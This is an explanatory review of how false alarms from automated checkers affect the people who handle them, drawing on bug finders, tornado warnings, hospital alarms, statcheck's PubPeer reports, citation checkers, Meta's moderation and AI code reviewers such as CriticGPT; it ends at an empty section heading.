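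In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey and colleagues (2010) describe what they learned from selling Coverity, a bug finder, to about 700 customers. In their experience, having more than 30% false reports easily causes trouble, because users ignore the tool and real bugs get lost among the false reports. The company aimed to keep the false share below 20% for its established checks, which is a flag precision above 80%. These figures are the makers' judgement rather than the result of a controlled comparison, though the makers had a commercial reason to study unhappy customers closely.

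Their account also suggests that distrust can sustain itself. A developer who distrusts the tool is more likely to dismiss a complicated report as false even when the bug is real, and the supposed false alarm then lowers trust further. One programmer rejected a correct report, mistakenly believing that the language allowed writing one place past the end of an array. Coverity saves such verdicts and reapplies them when the same report recurs, so a mistaken dismissal can keep a real bug hidden.

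According to Google's book on software engineering, which Abseil publishes online, users who misunderstand a correct warning react as they would to a false one. A tool can therefore lose trust through poor explanations as well as poor detection. Bessey and colleagues dropped some kinds of check because users could not follow the reports and would have taken them for false alarms. As a result, their tool missed errors it could have found. For many years, the dropped checks included those for concurrency errors, which arise when parts of a program run at the same time.

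The order of reports also matters. Bessey and colleagues found that if roughly the first three were false, people tended to dismiss the tool. Flag precision is an average over all reports, so it doesn't show whether the first few were false.

A bug finder's share of false reports can also grow over time, even if it checks new code as accurately as before. *False positives over time* (Reid, 2020) summarizes an observation by Andy Chou, one of Coverity's founders, that developers fix real bugs and leave the code behind false reports unchanged. Suppose the first run produces 100 reports, of which 80 are real, and the developers fix all 80. New code then adds ten reports, eight of them real. The second run lists those eight along with 22 false reports, so precision has fallen from 80% to 27%. Saving the developers' verdicts prevents old false reports from reappearing, but it may also hide real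 bugs that developers marked as false by mistake.

Developers leave many correctly reported bugs unfixed for reasons other than distrust. When Bessey and colleagues showed customers a bug that could crash their program, some shrugged and said they would get a call if it happened. Companies with more than about 1,000 reported bugs often fixed only new ones, because changing old code that works can break it. Developers also avoid tools that are slow, interrupt their usual work or give warnings they can't act on. A count of unfixed bugs is therefore weak evidence of alarm fatigue unless someone also records why developers didn't fix them.

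### Tornado warnings and the cry-wolf dispute

About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Forecasters call this share the false-alarm ratio, which equals one minus flag precision. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that between 1996 and 2004 Americans spent 234 million person-hours a year under tornado warnings, worth $2.7 billion a year.

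The strongest evidence that these false alarms also lead to deaths comes from Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*. They compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the false-alarm ratio in the areas the tornadoes struck. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and expected injuries were 14% to 32% higher, after adjusting for other influences, including the tornado's strength and the length of advance warning.

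Simmons and Sutter did not observe whether people took shelter, so ignored warnings are only one possible explanation. Areas with many false alarms might also have storms that are harder to forecast or homes that offer less protection. Statistical adjustment can remove only the differences that researchers have measured.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues note that much of the earlier research on tornadoes, hurricanes and floods had found no cry-wolf effect. Their interviewers telephoned 804 people in 17 counties, usually within a month of a tornado or a tornado warning, and asked what they had done. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter.

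But the actual false-alarm ratio did not predict how often people thought false alarms happened. This is a problem for the cry-wolf account, which assumes that people notice how often warnings are wrong. Residents might copy their neighbours in ignoring warnings, without forming any view of the ratio. Or some other difference between the counties might explain their behaviour. With only 17 counties, the study can't rule that out, however many people it interviewed in each.

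People also disagreed about what a false alarm is. When Trainor and colleagues asked for a definition, 41% of respondents described a reasonable warning about something that did not happen as predicted, and 35% described a warning given without good cause. The first group may be more forgiving, like the drivers in Lees and Lee's simulator, who kept trusting needless warnings when they could see the cause.

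The largest of these surveys, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), found no cry-wolf effect. It covered more than 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states and matched their answers to their counties' warning records. The average county false-alarm ratio was about 87%, but residents estimated that only 39% of warnings were false. Their estimates were uncorrelated with the actual ratios, which also did not predict whether people said they had taken protective action.

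People who believed that false alarms were common were slightly more likely to report taking action, contrary to the cry-wolf account. One possible reason, which Lim and colleagues did not test, is that people who follow warnings closely both act on them more often and remember more false ones.

Answers to their other questions were mixed. After a false alarm, 58% of people said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow the directions, but 38% said they would second-guess them. When people explained why they had not acted on a past warning, 1,341 said they had not thought the storm was a threat, and only 459 said they had doubted the alert's accuracy. Another 868 said experience had taught them they were not in danger, which could be a result of earlier false alarms.

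This survey may have missed a real effect. Each county had only about 13 tornado warnings in five years, so one or two tornadoes could change its false-alarm ratio considerably. Such noise makes any relationship harder to detect. About 30% of the participants lived in counties where every warning had been false, which left less variation to study. The survey also relied on people's memories of what they had done, sometimes long after the event.

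Taken together, the tornado studies suggest that people don't always respond less when the share of false alarms rises. False alarms may still do harm, since Simmons and Sutter found a large association between false alarms and deaths, and Trainor and colleagues associated them with less protective action. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service and their stated willingness to respond.

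The frequency of warnings may explain part of the difference from hospitals, since two or three tornado warnings a year are far fewer than 187 audible alarms per bed per day. People also have a strong reason to take a tornado warning seriously, and Lim and colleagues found that they mainly felt relief and gratitude after a false one.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters have raised their threshold for issuing tornado warnings, which means fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. Simmons and Sutter's estimates suggest that this trade-off would leave casualties about the same, because false alarms and warning time affected casualties by similar amounts.

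### Why busy wards complicate the evidence

False alarms and slow responses can have the same cause. In the study of the alarm manual, nearly 60% of alarms occurred during morning shifts, when nurses were also dealing with procedures, doctors' rounds and visitors. A nurse who responds slowly during a morning shift may be tired of false alarms or may be busy with another patient.

Caring for patients also sets off alarms. According to *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, nurses in a neonatal unit were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* describes an earlier count of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive-care unit. Of these, 68% were false, staff set off 26% by handling the patient or equipment, and only 5% led to a change in treatment. A nurse who sets off an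 alarm while moving a patient doesn't need to respond to it, so counting it as ignored exaggerates alarm fatigue.

Poor set-up can add to the number of false alarms. In San Francisco, staff had switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, and without it the monitor can mistake a paced heartbeat for an abnormal one. Alarm fatigue may also lead to more false alarms, because a nurse worn out by alarms may be less likely to adjust the settings. A correlation between the number of alarms and the quality of the response could therefore reflect effects in both directions.

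Dull work could have a similar effect in software and text checking, since attention can lapse during a long session even if every flag is right. The laboratory experiments largely avoid these problems and show that false alarms can weaken people's responses. The hospital records described here show how many needless alarms staff face, but not how much of the poor response on a ward comes from false alarms and how much from workload, boredom or bad settings.

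### What applies to reviewers of flagged text

Bug finders are the closest match to automated fact-checkers, because their reports are silent, can wait in a queue and may take minutes to verify. If Coverity's limit of 30% false reports applied to text, many checkers would exceed it. In the cardiology audit, 53% of flags did not point to a real error, and 64% of the lenient checker's flags in the earlier example were false. But the limit may differ for professional fact-checkers, because examining claims is their main job, while a programmer reading bug reports wants to finish something else.

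Flags that are correct but useless are likely to be common in text checking too. If a casual article gives a company's revenue as "$1.2bn" and the source says $1.24bn, a checker with strict instructions may correctly report a difference that no editor would change. A publisher that records only whether reviewers accepted or dismissed each flag can't tell this from a false alarm. It needs separate labels for flags that were wrong and flags that were right but required no change, because better detection will reduce only the wrong ones.

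Chou's point about accumulation applies when a checker examines the same document after every edit. Writers correct the real errors and keep the sentences that were wrongly flagged, so the flags on later drafts are mostly false. Reviewers who see the same mistaken flag a third time have good reason to skip it, but they may also skip a new flag beside it.

Text flags may cause less fatigue than hospital alarms because a reviewer can work through them in order and take a break, whereas a nurse may hear an alarm in one room while treating someone in another. But flags could also cause more fatigue, because a reviewer may never learn that a dismissed flag was correct. A nurse can often check an alarm by looking at the patient, and a missed emergency soon becomes obvious.

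The more reassuring tornado results are the hardest to apply to fact-checking. A family that shelters from a tornado that never comes may be grateful, but a reviewer who looks up a flagged claim and finds it correct has only lost a few minutes, and this may happen dozens of times a day.

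## Case reports of text checkers in use

A false flag can harm the person who wrote the text more than it harms a reviewer, especially if the flag is public. In the three cases described here, the writers had not asked for a check. A program recalculated psychologists' published statistics, software searched researchers' reference lists for made-up references, and Meta removed or labelled people's posts on Facebook and Instagram.

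### How statcheck works

Statcheck, a free program developed at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, looks for statistical mistakes in psychology papers. It compares a reported p-value with the other numbers in the same result, so it needs no outside reference source. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. Psychologists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below .05.

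*statcheck a spellchecker for statistics* (Nuijten, 2018), by one of statcheck's developers, gives the example "t(58) = 1.91, p < .05". The test statistic is 1.91, and 58 is the degrees of freedom, which depends on the sample size. Together they give a p-value of .06, so the reported numbers don't support the claim of significance.

*The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)* (Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues, 2015) describes how statcheck works. It converts an article to plain text, finds results written in the American Psychological Association's standard format, recalculates each p-value and flags any that don't match. It also allows for rounding. For example, a t of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of .055, but statcheck accepts "p < .05" because the unrounded t could have been as high as 2.05, which gives .0498. It skips most tables and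 any result with an extra number in the middle.

Statcheck flagged 9.7% of 258,105 results from eight journals. About half of the papers with results it could read had at least one flag.

### Public reports on 50,000 papers

*688,112 Statistical Results* describes a much larger scan. Chris Hartgerink, then a doctoral student at Tilburg, ran statcheck on 167,318 psychology articles. It could read results in 50,845 of them. From late August 2016, he posted a report on each of these to PubPeer, a website where people comment on published papers, and the authors received an email. If statcheck flagged the same share of results as in the earlier study, the reports contained about 67,000 flags.

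Some authors were pleased. According to Motherboard, one psychologist with a clean report asked on Twitter whether she could frame it. One team learned from its report that it had given the wrong degrees of freedom, and a member called the project a "great service".

Others objected to the publicity. In Retraction Watch's *Here's why more than 50,000 psychology studies are about to have PubPeer entries*, the Oxford psychologist Dorothy Bishop said it was irritating to get an email about a paper in which statcheck had found no errors. Statcheck flagged two results in another of her papers. Bishop agreed that the record needed fixing, because a degree of freedom was missing, but she thought the p-values statcheck had questioned were right.

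Pesquisa FAPESP's *Questioning statistics* reports stronger reactions. Mathias Kauff, a German psychologist, said he felt "a bit frightened and exposed". He attributed the errors in his paper to harmless rounding. Susan Fiske, a former president of the Association for Psychological Science, called such unsolicited checking "a new kind of harassment".

In October, the German Psychological Society formally protested in *Statcheck scans full-text articles for statistical errors* (2016). The society complained that authors had no chance to check or answer the reports before publication, and that false flags were hard to remove afterwards. It wanted PubPeer entries based on false alarms taken down at once, and said nobody should use statcheck in scientific articles or public postings until its error rates were known.

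### Schmidt's 30 false alarms

Schmidt (2016), in *Sources of false positives and false negatives in the STATCHECK algorithm*, reviewed Statcheck's reports on two of his own papers. Thirty of the 35 flags were false.

Most of the false flags on the first paper came from a statistical correction. When researchers test the same people repeatedly, the standard calculation can make p-values too small. The usual correction multiplies the degrees of freedom by a number between 0 and 1, which raises the p-value but doesn't change the test statistic. Psychologists customarily report the corrected p-value with the original degrees of freedom. One of Schmidt's results was F(3, 21) = 6.47, p = .017. Statcheck recalculated the p-value from the original degrees of freedom, got .003 and flagged the result.

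Corrections for running many tests cause the same problem. A researcher who runs five tests may multiply each p-value by five, so that .01 becomes .05, and statcheck will report a mismatch. Schmidt pointed out the perverse result that statcheck flags a paper that makes a necessary correction but passes one that omits it.

One-sided tests, which look for an effect in only one direction, can also cause false alarms. Statcheck accepts a p-value that would be right for a one-sided test if the article contains a term such as "one-tailed". But *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, the program's manual, notes that statcheck still flags correct p-values when the effect is in the opposite direction to the prediction. If a researcher predicts a decrease but finds an increase, with t(58) = 1.91, the correct one-sided p-value is .97, but statcheck accepts only values that match .06 or .03.

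Other false alarms come from notation. Hartgerink found that the version of statcheck he had used misread one kind of squared t statistic as chi-squared, a different test, in 151 papers. *statcheck is flawed by design and no valid spell checker* (2024) reports that the program treats any squared statistic this way, including R², a common measure of how well a model fits. Statcheck also flags "p = .000", because a p-value can't be exactly zero. That is a false alarm if the reader accepts .000 as a rounded figure.

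The developers had known about the corrections but thought them too rare to matter. They had found the word "Bonferroni", the name of a common correction, in only 0.3% of 30,717 articles. Schmidt found it in 7.6% of about 800 papers on his own computer. *The validity of the tool "statcheck" in discovering statistical reporting inconsistencies* (2017), a later study by Nuijten and colleagues, reported that corrections were more common than the developers had first estimated but did not explain the high rate of inconsistencies in psychology. A separate analysis that Schmidt cites supports this conclusion, because the reported p-value was too low in about two-thirds of the inconsistencies, whereas a correction makes it higher than statcheck expects.

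### How often statcheck's flags are wrong

The 2017 study reported that statcheck's accuracy was between 96.2% and 99.9%, depending on the settings. Schmidt used the study's counts to calculate that only 60% of the flags were correct. The table compares those counts with Schmidt's two papers and with an independent test, *Fidelity of Statistical Reporting in 10 Years of Cyber Security User Studies* (2020). The full counts are in a comment under Nuijten's article.

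| Sample | Results read | Correct flags | False alarms | False-alarm rate | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's two papers | 137 | 5 | 30 | 23% | 14% |
| Developers' 2017 study | 685 | 29 | 19 | 2.9% | 60% |
| Security user studies | 252 | 29 | 5 | 2.2% | 85% |

Both figures for the 2017 study can be true because only 5% of the results were inconsistent, so a program that flagged nothing would still have been 95% accurate. Bishop had said she would be content with 99% accuracy and unhappy with 90%, but she could not have worked out from either figure how likely a flag on her own paper was to be right.

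The base rate also explains most of the gap between the last two rows. In the security studies, 11.5% of the results were inconsistent. At that base rate, the 2017 study's detection and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 79%.

Schmidt's papers show that statcheck's errors cluster. A psychologist who always uses the same correction can get more than a dozen false flags on one paper, while a colleague with simpler designs gets none. The papers can't show how often statcheck is wrong in general, because Schmidt wrote about them after seeing that their reports were full of false alarms. If 60% precision held for all of the estimated 67,000 flags, about 26,000 were false, but the 60% comes from a sample of only 48 flags.

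Statcheck also misses errors in results it can't read. In the 2017 study, it failed to recognize 435 of 1,120 tests. Schmidt assumed errors were as common in those tests as in the rest and estimated that statcheck had flagged only 52% of all inconsistent results.

### What the developers and journals did

Five days after the society's statement, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2016) defended the program in *Response to Statement by the Executive Board of the German Psychological Society* and said that the PubPeer project was Hartgerink's own. They said the posts were public because no documented corrections had followed when they wrote to authors privately about errors in the past.

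In a separate reply with the same title, Hartgerink (2016) promised to rescan the papers with a newer version of statcheck and post new reports correcting the false alarms that version had fixed. Seven months later, Schmidt wrote that even demonstrably wrong entries remained uncorrected.

Journals continued to adopt statcheck, but to check papers before publication. *Psychological Science* began using it on submitted manuscripts. PsychOpen, a publisher of psychology journals, has run it on every accepted research article since the start of 2017 and asks authors to correct any inconsistencies before publication. Schmidt and the German society had both recommended that authors use statcheck on their own manuscripts, so they objected mainly to publishing its flags without a human check.

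### Real references that look invented

Language models sometimes produce references to papers that don't exist. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found such references in 20 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and in 275 papers in 2025. *CheckIfExist* (2026) reports that people found 50 invented references in papers under review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

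A reference checker splits each entry into title, authors, venue and year, then searches one or more databases for the closest record. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) describes a tool that scores how well the title, authors and venue match, then labels the reference trustworthy, partially supported or likely fabricated. The tool flagged the great majority of a set of confirmed fabricated references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Because the set contains no real references, the result measures the tool's detection rate but not its false alarm rate.

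Real references fail to match for ordinary reasons. The first three examples in this table come from the literature on statcheck, and the others are invented.

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Hartgerink's data paper exists as a preprint and as a journal article, each with its own identifier |
| Year | The first statcheck study appeared online in 2015 and in print in 2016, and authors cite both years |
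| Names | Hartgerink's preprint merges the program's authors, Epskamp and Nuijten, into "Nuijten, S.E..M.B." |
| Title | A preprint gets a new title when a journal publishes it |
| Database coverage | The reference is to a government report that the database doesn't include |

The third example cites a real program by two real people, but a checker that searched for the author "S.E..M.B. Nuijten" would find nobody. A person can usually see the match at once, as with fractions and decimals in answer keys.

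*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) reports that an automated search matched 95.1% of references. When the researchers examined the rest by hand, they found that the real ones had usually gone unmatched because the source wasn't academic or the software had misread the title. If a journal flagged every unmatched reference, a paper with 40 references would get about two flags on average. If one reference in 200 were invented, about nine in ten of those flags would be false, even if the checker caught every invention.

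The researchers therefore ran a second search on Google Scholar. They then used the rate of unmatched references from before language models came into use as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented, without judging any particular reference. This method can estimate how many references are invented across a whole field, but an editor can't use it to identify them.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, did judge individual references, which took much more work. It selected 904 references that its first matching step had missed and that seemed to come from computing education venues. A title search found matches for all but 239. Reviewers then searched for these by hand and called a reference invented only if repeated searches failed and it contained verifiably fabricated details; a missing author or venue was not enough.

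*HalluCitation Matters* suggests a quicker check, which is to count the unmatched references. Misread titles rarely affect several references in a row, so a paper with many unmatched references probably does contain invented ones. But most of the papers with invented references contained only a few, and false alarms are hardest to rule out in those papers. Schmidt's experience is also a reason for caution, because an author with an unusual citation style or many sources outside the database could get a long run of false flags.

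Counts of disputed flags are harder to find than counts of invented references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a review of current tools, warns of false alarms and of real works missing from databases. An author can often settle a disputed flag by sending a link, if the editor asks before rejecting the paper.

### Meta's removals and its fact-checkers

On January 7, 2025, Meta announced changes to two systems that people often confuse. One relied heavily on automation to remove posts that broke the company's rules, such as those on hate speech or harassment. The other sent suspicious claims to independent fact-checking organizations, whose staff checked them against evidence. When the fact-checkers rated a post false, Meta labelled it and showed it to fewer people. Meta also used software to find near-identical copies and give them the same label.

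Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote in a post called *More Speech and Fewer Mistakes* that Meta removed millions of items a day in December 2024, less than 1% of everything people posted. He estimated that one or two in every ten of these removals may have been mistakes. That would be a flag precision of 80% to 90%. Meta would have wrongly removed fewer than two posts in a thousand, but made 100,000 to 200,000 mistakes for every million removals. Kaplan did not explain how Meta reached its estimate.

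Coverity's makers would have considered that precision acceptable for a bug finder. But a person whose post has disappeared can't dismiss the false alarm the way a programmer dismisses a false bug report, and can only appeal.

Kaplan said the fact-checkers' biases affected what they chose to check and how, but he gave no error rate for them. The estimate of one or two mistakes in ten applies to removals, so it doesn't show how accurate the fact-checkers were. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the fact-checkers had been too politically biased and had destroyed more trust than they had created. A biased choice of claims can be unfair even if every verdict is right, so it isn't a false alarm in the sense used here.

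The International Fact-Checking Network, which represents many of the organizations, replied in an open letter to Zuckerberg. It said that Meta had never given fact-checkers the power to remove posts or accounts, and that Meta's own staff decided how to label and demote what fact-checkers rated false. The network also said that fact-checkers had suggested less intrusive labels, but Meta had not acted on the suggestions. It added that Meta required its partners to meet standards of nonpartisanship, which outside assessors reviewed every year.

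Meta ended the fact-checking programme in the United States that April and replaced it with Community Notes, which users write and rate. It also raised the confidence its software needed before removing a post, and began relying on user reports instead of automatic searches to find less serious violations. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful material as a result, as usually happens when a threshold is raised. Meta announced the changes two weeks before Donald Trump, a longstanding critic of its moderation, returned to office, so mistaken removals may not have been its only reason.

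### Who pays for a public false flag

The cost rule gives a sensible threshold only if the operator counts the burden of false alarms on other people. Posting another automated report on PubPeer took Hartgerink almost no effort, while the papers' authors had to check the flags and decide whether to answer. If each of the estimated 26,000 false flags took ten minutes to check, authors spent more than 4,000 hours on them. An operator who ignores this burden will set C_false close to zero and, following the rule, flag almost everything.

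Suppose instead that a public false flag wastes an hour of an author's time, and an uncorrected error wastes an hour of later researchers' time. Flags should then be public only if they are more than 50% likely to be right. The average flag in the 2017 study meets that threshold, but the flags on Schmidt's papers fall far short. A commenter on Retraction Watch's article proposed leaving out papers that mention a correction when posting in public, and keeping the stricter setting for authors checking their own drafts. That rule would have helped Schmidt.

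An hour may underestimate the harm. PubPeer was known for exposing fraud, and Schmidt complained that neither authors nor the public could tell whether a report was a friendly reminder or an accusation of misconduct. He also found that the emails seemed not to reach authors who had moved to another institution, so a false flag could stay online without the author knowing. Authors who did know could reply, but the flag stayed above their reply.

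When a journal runs statcheck before publication, the author only has to explain a false flag to the editor. But authors may find it easier to rewrite a correct result in a form that the program accepts. They can also avoid flags by putting their results in a table, where statcheck usually can't read them.

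## Trials of ways to reduce false alarms

OpenAI chose to let its AI code reviewer miss some bugs so that programmers would trust the comments it did make. The reviewer reads proposed changes to a program and comments on likely bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that developers bypass a slow or noisy checker, however good it is at finding bugs.

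### Raising the threshold

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost. If p is the probability that a comment is right, that means

p × C_saved − C_check − (1 − p) × C_false > 0

Here C_saved is the harm that a correct comment prevents, C_check is the cost of verifying any comment, and C_false is the further damage from a false alarm. The reviewer should therefore comment when

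p > (C_check + C_false) / (C_saved + C_false)

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour and every comment takes three minutes to check. If a false alarm does no further damage, the cutoff is 5%. If each false alarm also makes developers more likely to skip later comments, and this does as much harm as losing 20 minutes, the cutoff rises to 29%. The earlier rule left out this loss of trust. OpenAI's formula includes a term for it, but the post doesn't give its value.

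The formula also applies to comments that are correct but trivial. A comment about a typo in someone's private research notebook saves almost nothing, so it may not be worth the time it takes to read.

Developers can change the reviewer's threshold by instructing it to report only the most critical and certain problems, as many findings as possible, or something in between. But some of the improvement came from making the checker itself more accurate. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for code review helped further.

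According to the post, developers changed their code after 52.7% of comments, and more than 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. Neither figure measures flag precision, because a developer may leave a real bug alone or make a change that wasn't needed, and the people who react may not be typical. The text of the post gives no false-alarm rate or detection rate. It does say that fewer changes needed bug fixes later, which suggests fewer missed errors, but it gives no numbers for this. It also warns that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

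OpenAI accepts more false alarms from the checkers it uses in training, where catching mistakes matters more and no developer has to read the flags. The experiments with mathematics answers suggest some caution, since rejecting correct answers can also slow training.

Hospitals can raise a monitor's threshold by widening its limits or delaying its alarms. In the San Francisco alarm records, a 30-second delay on alarms for ventricular tachycardia would have silenced the 156 true alarms for short episodes, but staff would have heard about the 12 life-threatening ones half a minute late. Raising the heart-rate limit for the patient whose rate hovered around the default limit looks safer, because the monitor could still have warned of a further rise. These are inferences from recorded alarms, and a trial would need to count emergencies found late as well as alarms avoided.

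### CriticGPT and the cost of longer critiques

An older OpenAI system shows what happens when a checker reports more problems. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to criticize code written by ChatGPT. Contractors hid bugs in the code and described each one. They then compared several critiques of the same code, and training rewarded the kind of critique they preferred.

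CriticGPT caught many more hidden bugs than contractors working alone, who typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Longer critiques tended to catch more bugs, but they were also more likely to include invented bugs and trivial complaints.

The researchers controlled this trade-off with a search. For each piece of code, they sampled 28 critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of passages criticized

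A larger bonus favours longer critiques, so it works much like a lower threshold.

In another test, contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and edited it. They often deleted comments and less often added their own. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, so people could remove false alarms without losing many real bugs. The editing took expert time, though. The main test sets also contained only code with known bugs, so the results don't measure how often CriticGPT would flag a bug-free program.

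### Alarms that show how likely they are to be right

A checker can flag some claims as "probably wrong" and others as "possibly wrong", so that people can decide which flags to act on. Psychologists call these graded warnings likelihood alarms.

In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk tested three alarm systems on 44 students in a simulated chemical plant. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected 100 containers, 30 of them faulty. After each alert, they had five seconds to decide whether to repair the container, and they couldn't inspect it themselves. All three systems were equally good at detecting faults, and each raised 68 alerts. The researchers told the students beforehand how often each kind of alert was right.

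| System | Alert | Number of alerts | Share that were true | Average number acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of alert | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two kinds | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Two kinds | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three kinds | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three kinds | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Three kinds | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

The students had only the alert to guide them, so these figures imply about 22 needless repairs with one kind of alert, 10 with two and 9 with three. Both graded systems significantly reduced needless repairs, but neither significantly reduced the number of faults students missed.

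The students lost the same number of points for either kind of mistake. Each alert from the ungraded system was more likely to be false than true, so they would have lost the fewest points by ignoring them all. The graded systems at least gave them 16 alerts that were clearly worth acting on.

Grading may not be the whole explanation. Students with three kinds of alert ignored nearly all the yellow ones, so they may in effect have been using a system with a higher threshold. An ungraded system that raised only the red and amber alerts would have had a precision of about 68%. The researchers suggest testing whether such a system works as well as the graded one.

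Wiczorek and colleagues also report that, in an earlier experiment, people acted on about 70% of ungraded alarms. With a graded system, they acted on 99% of the strong alarms and 31% of the weak warnings. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2014) found that people also trusted the graded system more and did better at their other task.

Pilots gained much less from graded alerts. Colcombe (2006), in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, ran four experiments, each with 12 student pilots who watched for aircraft on a collision course while doing a second task. The graded system had a middle level for aircraft predicted to pass three or four miles away. Only those at three miles counted as conflicts, so half of the middle alerts needed a response.

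In two of the experiments, the graded alerts slowed responses by more than a second on average. The alerts made pilots more accurate in one condition and less accurate in another, and never improved performance on the second task. Wickens and Colcombe also report that the alerts made steering slightly worse in the first experiment.

Grading the alerts also failed to remove the main drawback of a low threshold, a delay of about a second in responding. The delay appeared mostly with graded alerts.

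The results probably differed partly because the pilots could see the traffic for themselves, while the students had only the alert. Someone reviewing text can look up the source, but this may take minutes. Grading might therefore help reviewers more than it helped the pilots, though neither experiment tested this.

A checker can also grade flags by severity. Prescribing software could interrupt a doctor only for dangerous drug combinations and put milder ones in a list. Severity is separate from likelihood, so an unlikely error in a drug dose may deserve more attention than a certain rounding error. If the software blocks an order until the doctor changes it, compliance is a poor measure of the system, because even doctors who think the alert is wrong will comply.

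### Letting the checker answer "cannot tell"

A checker that withholds its least certain verdicts usually makes fewer mistakes in the verdicts it gives. This is called selective prediction. The usual measures are coverage (the share of claims that receive a verdict) and the error rate among those verdicts.

Suppose the checker from the earlier example answers "cannot tell" on 500 of its 10,000 claims. Without that option, it would have flagged 400 of them, 60 correctly, and accepted the other 100, 10 of which were false. These numbers are invented.

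| | Verdict on every claim | "Cannot tell" on 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 100% | 95% |
| Error rate among verdicts | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Correct flags | 270 | 210 |
| False alarms | 485 | 145 |
| Flag precision | 36% | 59% |
| Wrong claims accepted | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong claims left undecided | 0 | 70 |

Cutting the error rate by two-thirds lowered coverage by five percentage points and left 70 wrong claims among the undecided ones. If nobody reads the undecided claims, 90 errors get through instead of 30. If reviewers read them along with the flagged claims, they have 855 claims to check instead of 755.

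The option therefore saves work only if an automated step, such as a wider search or a second model, can settle most of the undecided claims. A second model helped to separate good flags from bad ones in the cardiology audit.

Readers may also treat "cannot tell" as a verdict. In the headline experiments, this answer sometimes changed what people believed, so a chatbot that shows it to the public needs to explain what it means.

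### Showing the evidence with the flag

A reviewer can check a flag faster if it comes with the passage that prompted it. The closest evidence comes from alarm experiments in which people could look at the underlying data. Wiczorek and Manzey found that this option improved decisions about both graded and ungraded alarms. However, people did worse at their other task when the alarms were ungraded. They didn't when the alarms were graded, perhaps because the grades showed which alarms were worth checking.

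Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined the results of earlier experiments and found that people more often acted on alarms without checking them when flag precision was higher, and checked more often when the automation was less accurate. In one of Schuler's own experiments, people who knew how likely the automation was to be right adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who had to learn this from experience.

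A passage quoted by a text checker gives the reviewer less information than the full data in those experiments, because the checker selects what to quote. The quotation should help when the checker has found the right passage but misread it. If the checker has found the wrong passage, such as one about a different group of patients, the quotation may make the false alarm more convincing. A link to the full source would let the reviewer notice this.

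A direct test would give reviewers a mixture of correct and false flags, with and without quotations, and count the dismissals of each kind separately, because a fall in the total could mean that reviewers were catching more real errors or that they were believing more false alarms.

### Removing checks that users reject

False alarms often come from a few kinds of check, so switching those off can do less damage than raising the threshold for every check. Suppose 200 of the 755 flags in the earlier example come from comparing dates, and only 10 of those are right. Removing the date check would eliminate 190 false alarms and raise precision from 36% to 47%, but the checker would miss 10 more errors. Changing the checker to recognize different date formats might still catch those 10 but would take more work.

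Google manages its bug finders in a similar way. *Tricorder*, by Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, describes the platform that brings these tools together and fits them into programmers' normal work. According to a summary of Google's rules by the software company Sourcegraph, a new check must be easy to understand, easy to act on and capable of significantly improving code quality, and it must produce fewer than 10% "effective false positives". Programmers can object to a warning by pressing a "Not useful" button.

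An effective false positive is a warning that the programmer doesn't act on, whether or not it is correct. Abseil gives the example of a check for Java programs that looks for a confusing command named "contains", which searches the values in a table, though programmers often use it when they mean to search the keys. If a programmer did want to search the values, the warning is technically wrong, but Google doesn't count it as an effective false positive if the programmer then switches to the clearer command "containsValue".

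This measure suits code, where a needless change can still make a program easier to read, but it is riskier for text. If a writer believes a false alarm and changes a correct number to a wrong one, the measure counts the flag as a success. It also counts a correct flag as a failure if the writer ignores it. Google's limit applies only to unhelpful warnings, so it doesn't show how many bugs get through when a check fails to qualify.

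### How to monitor a checker in use

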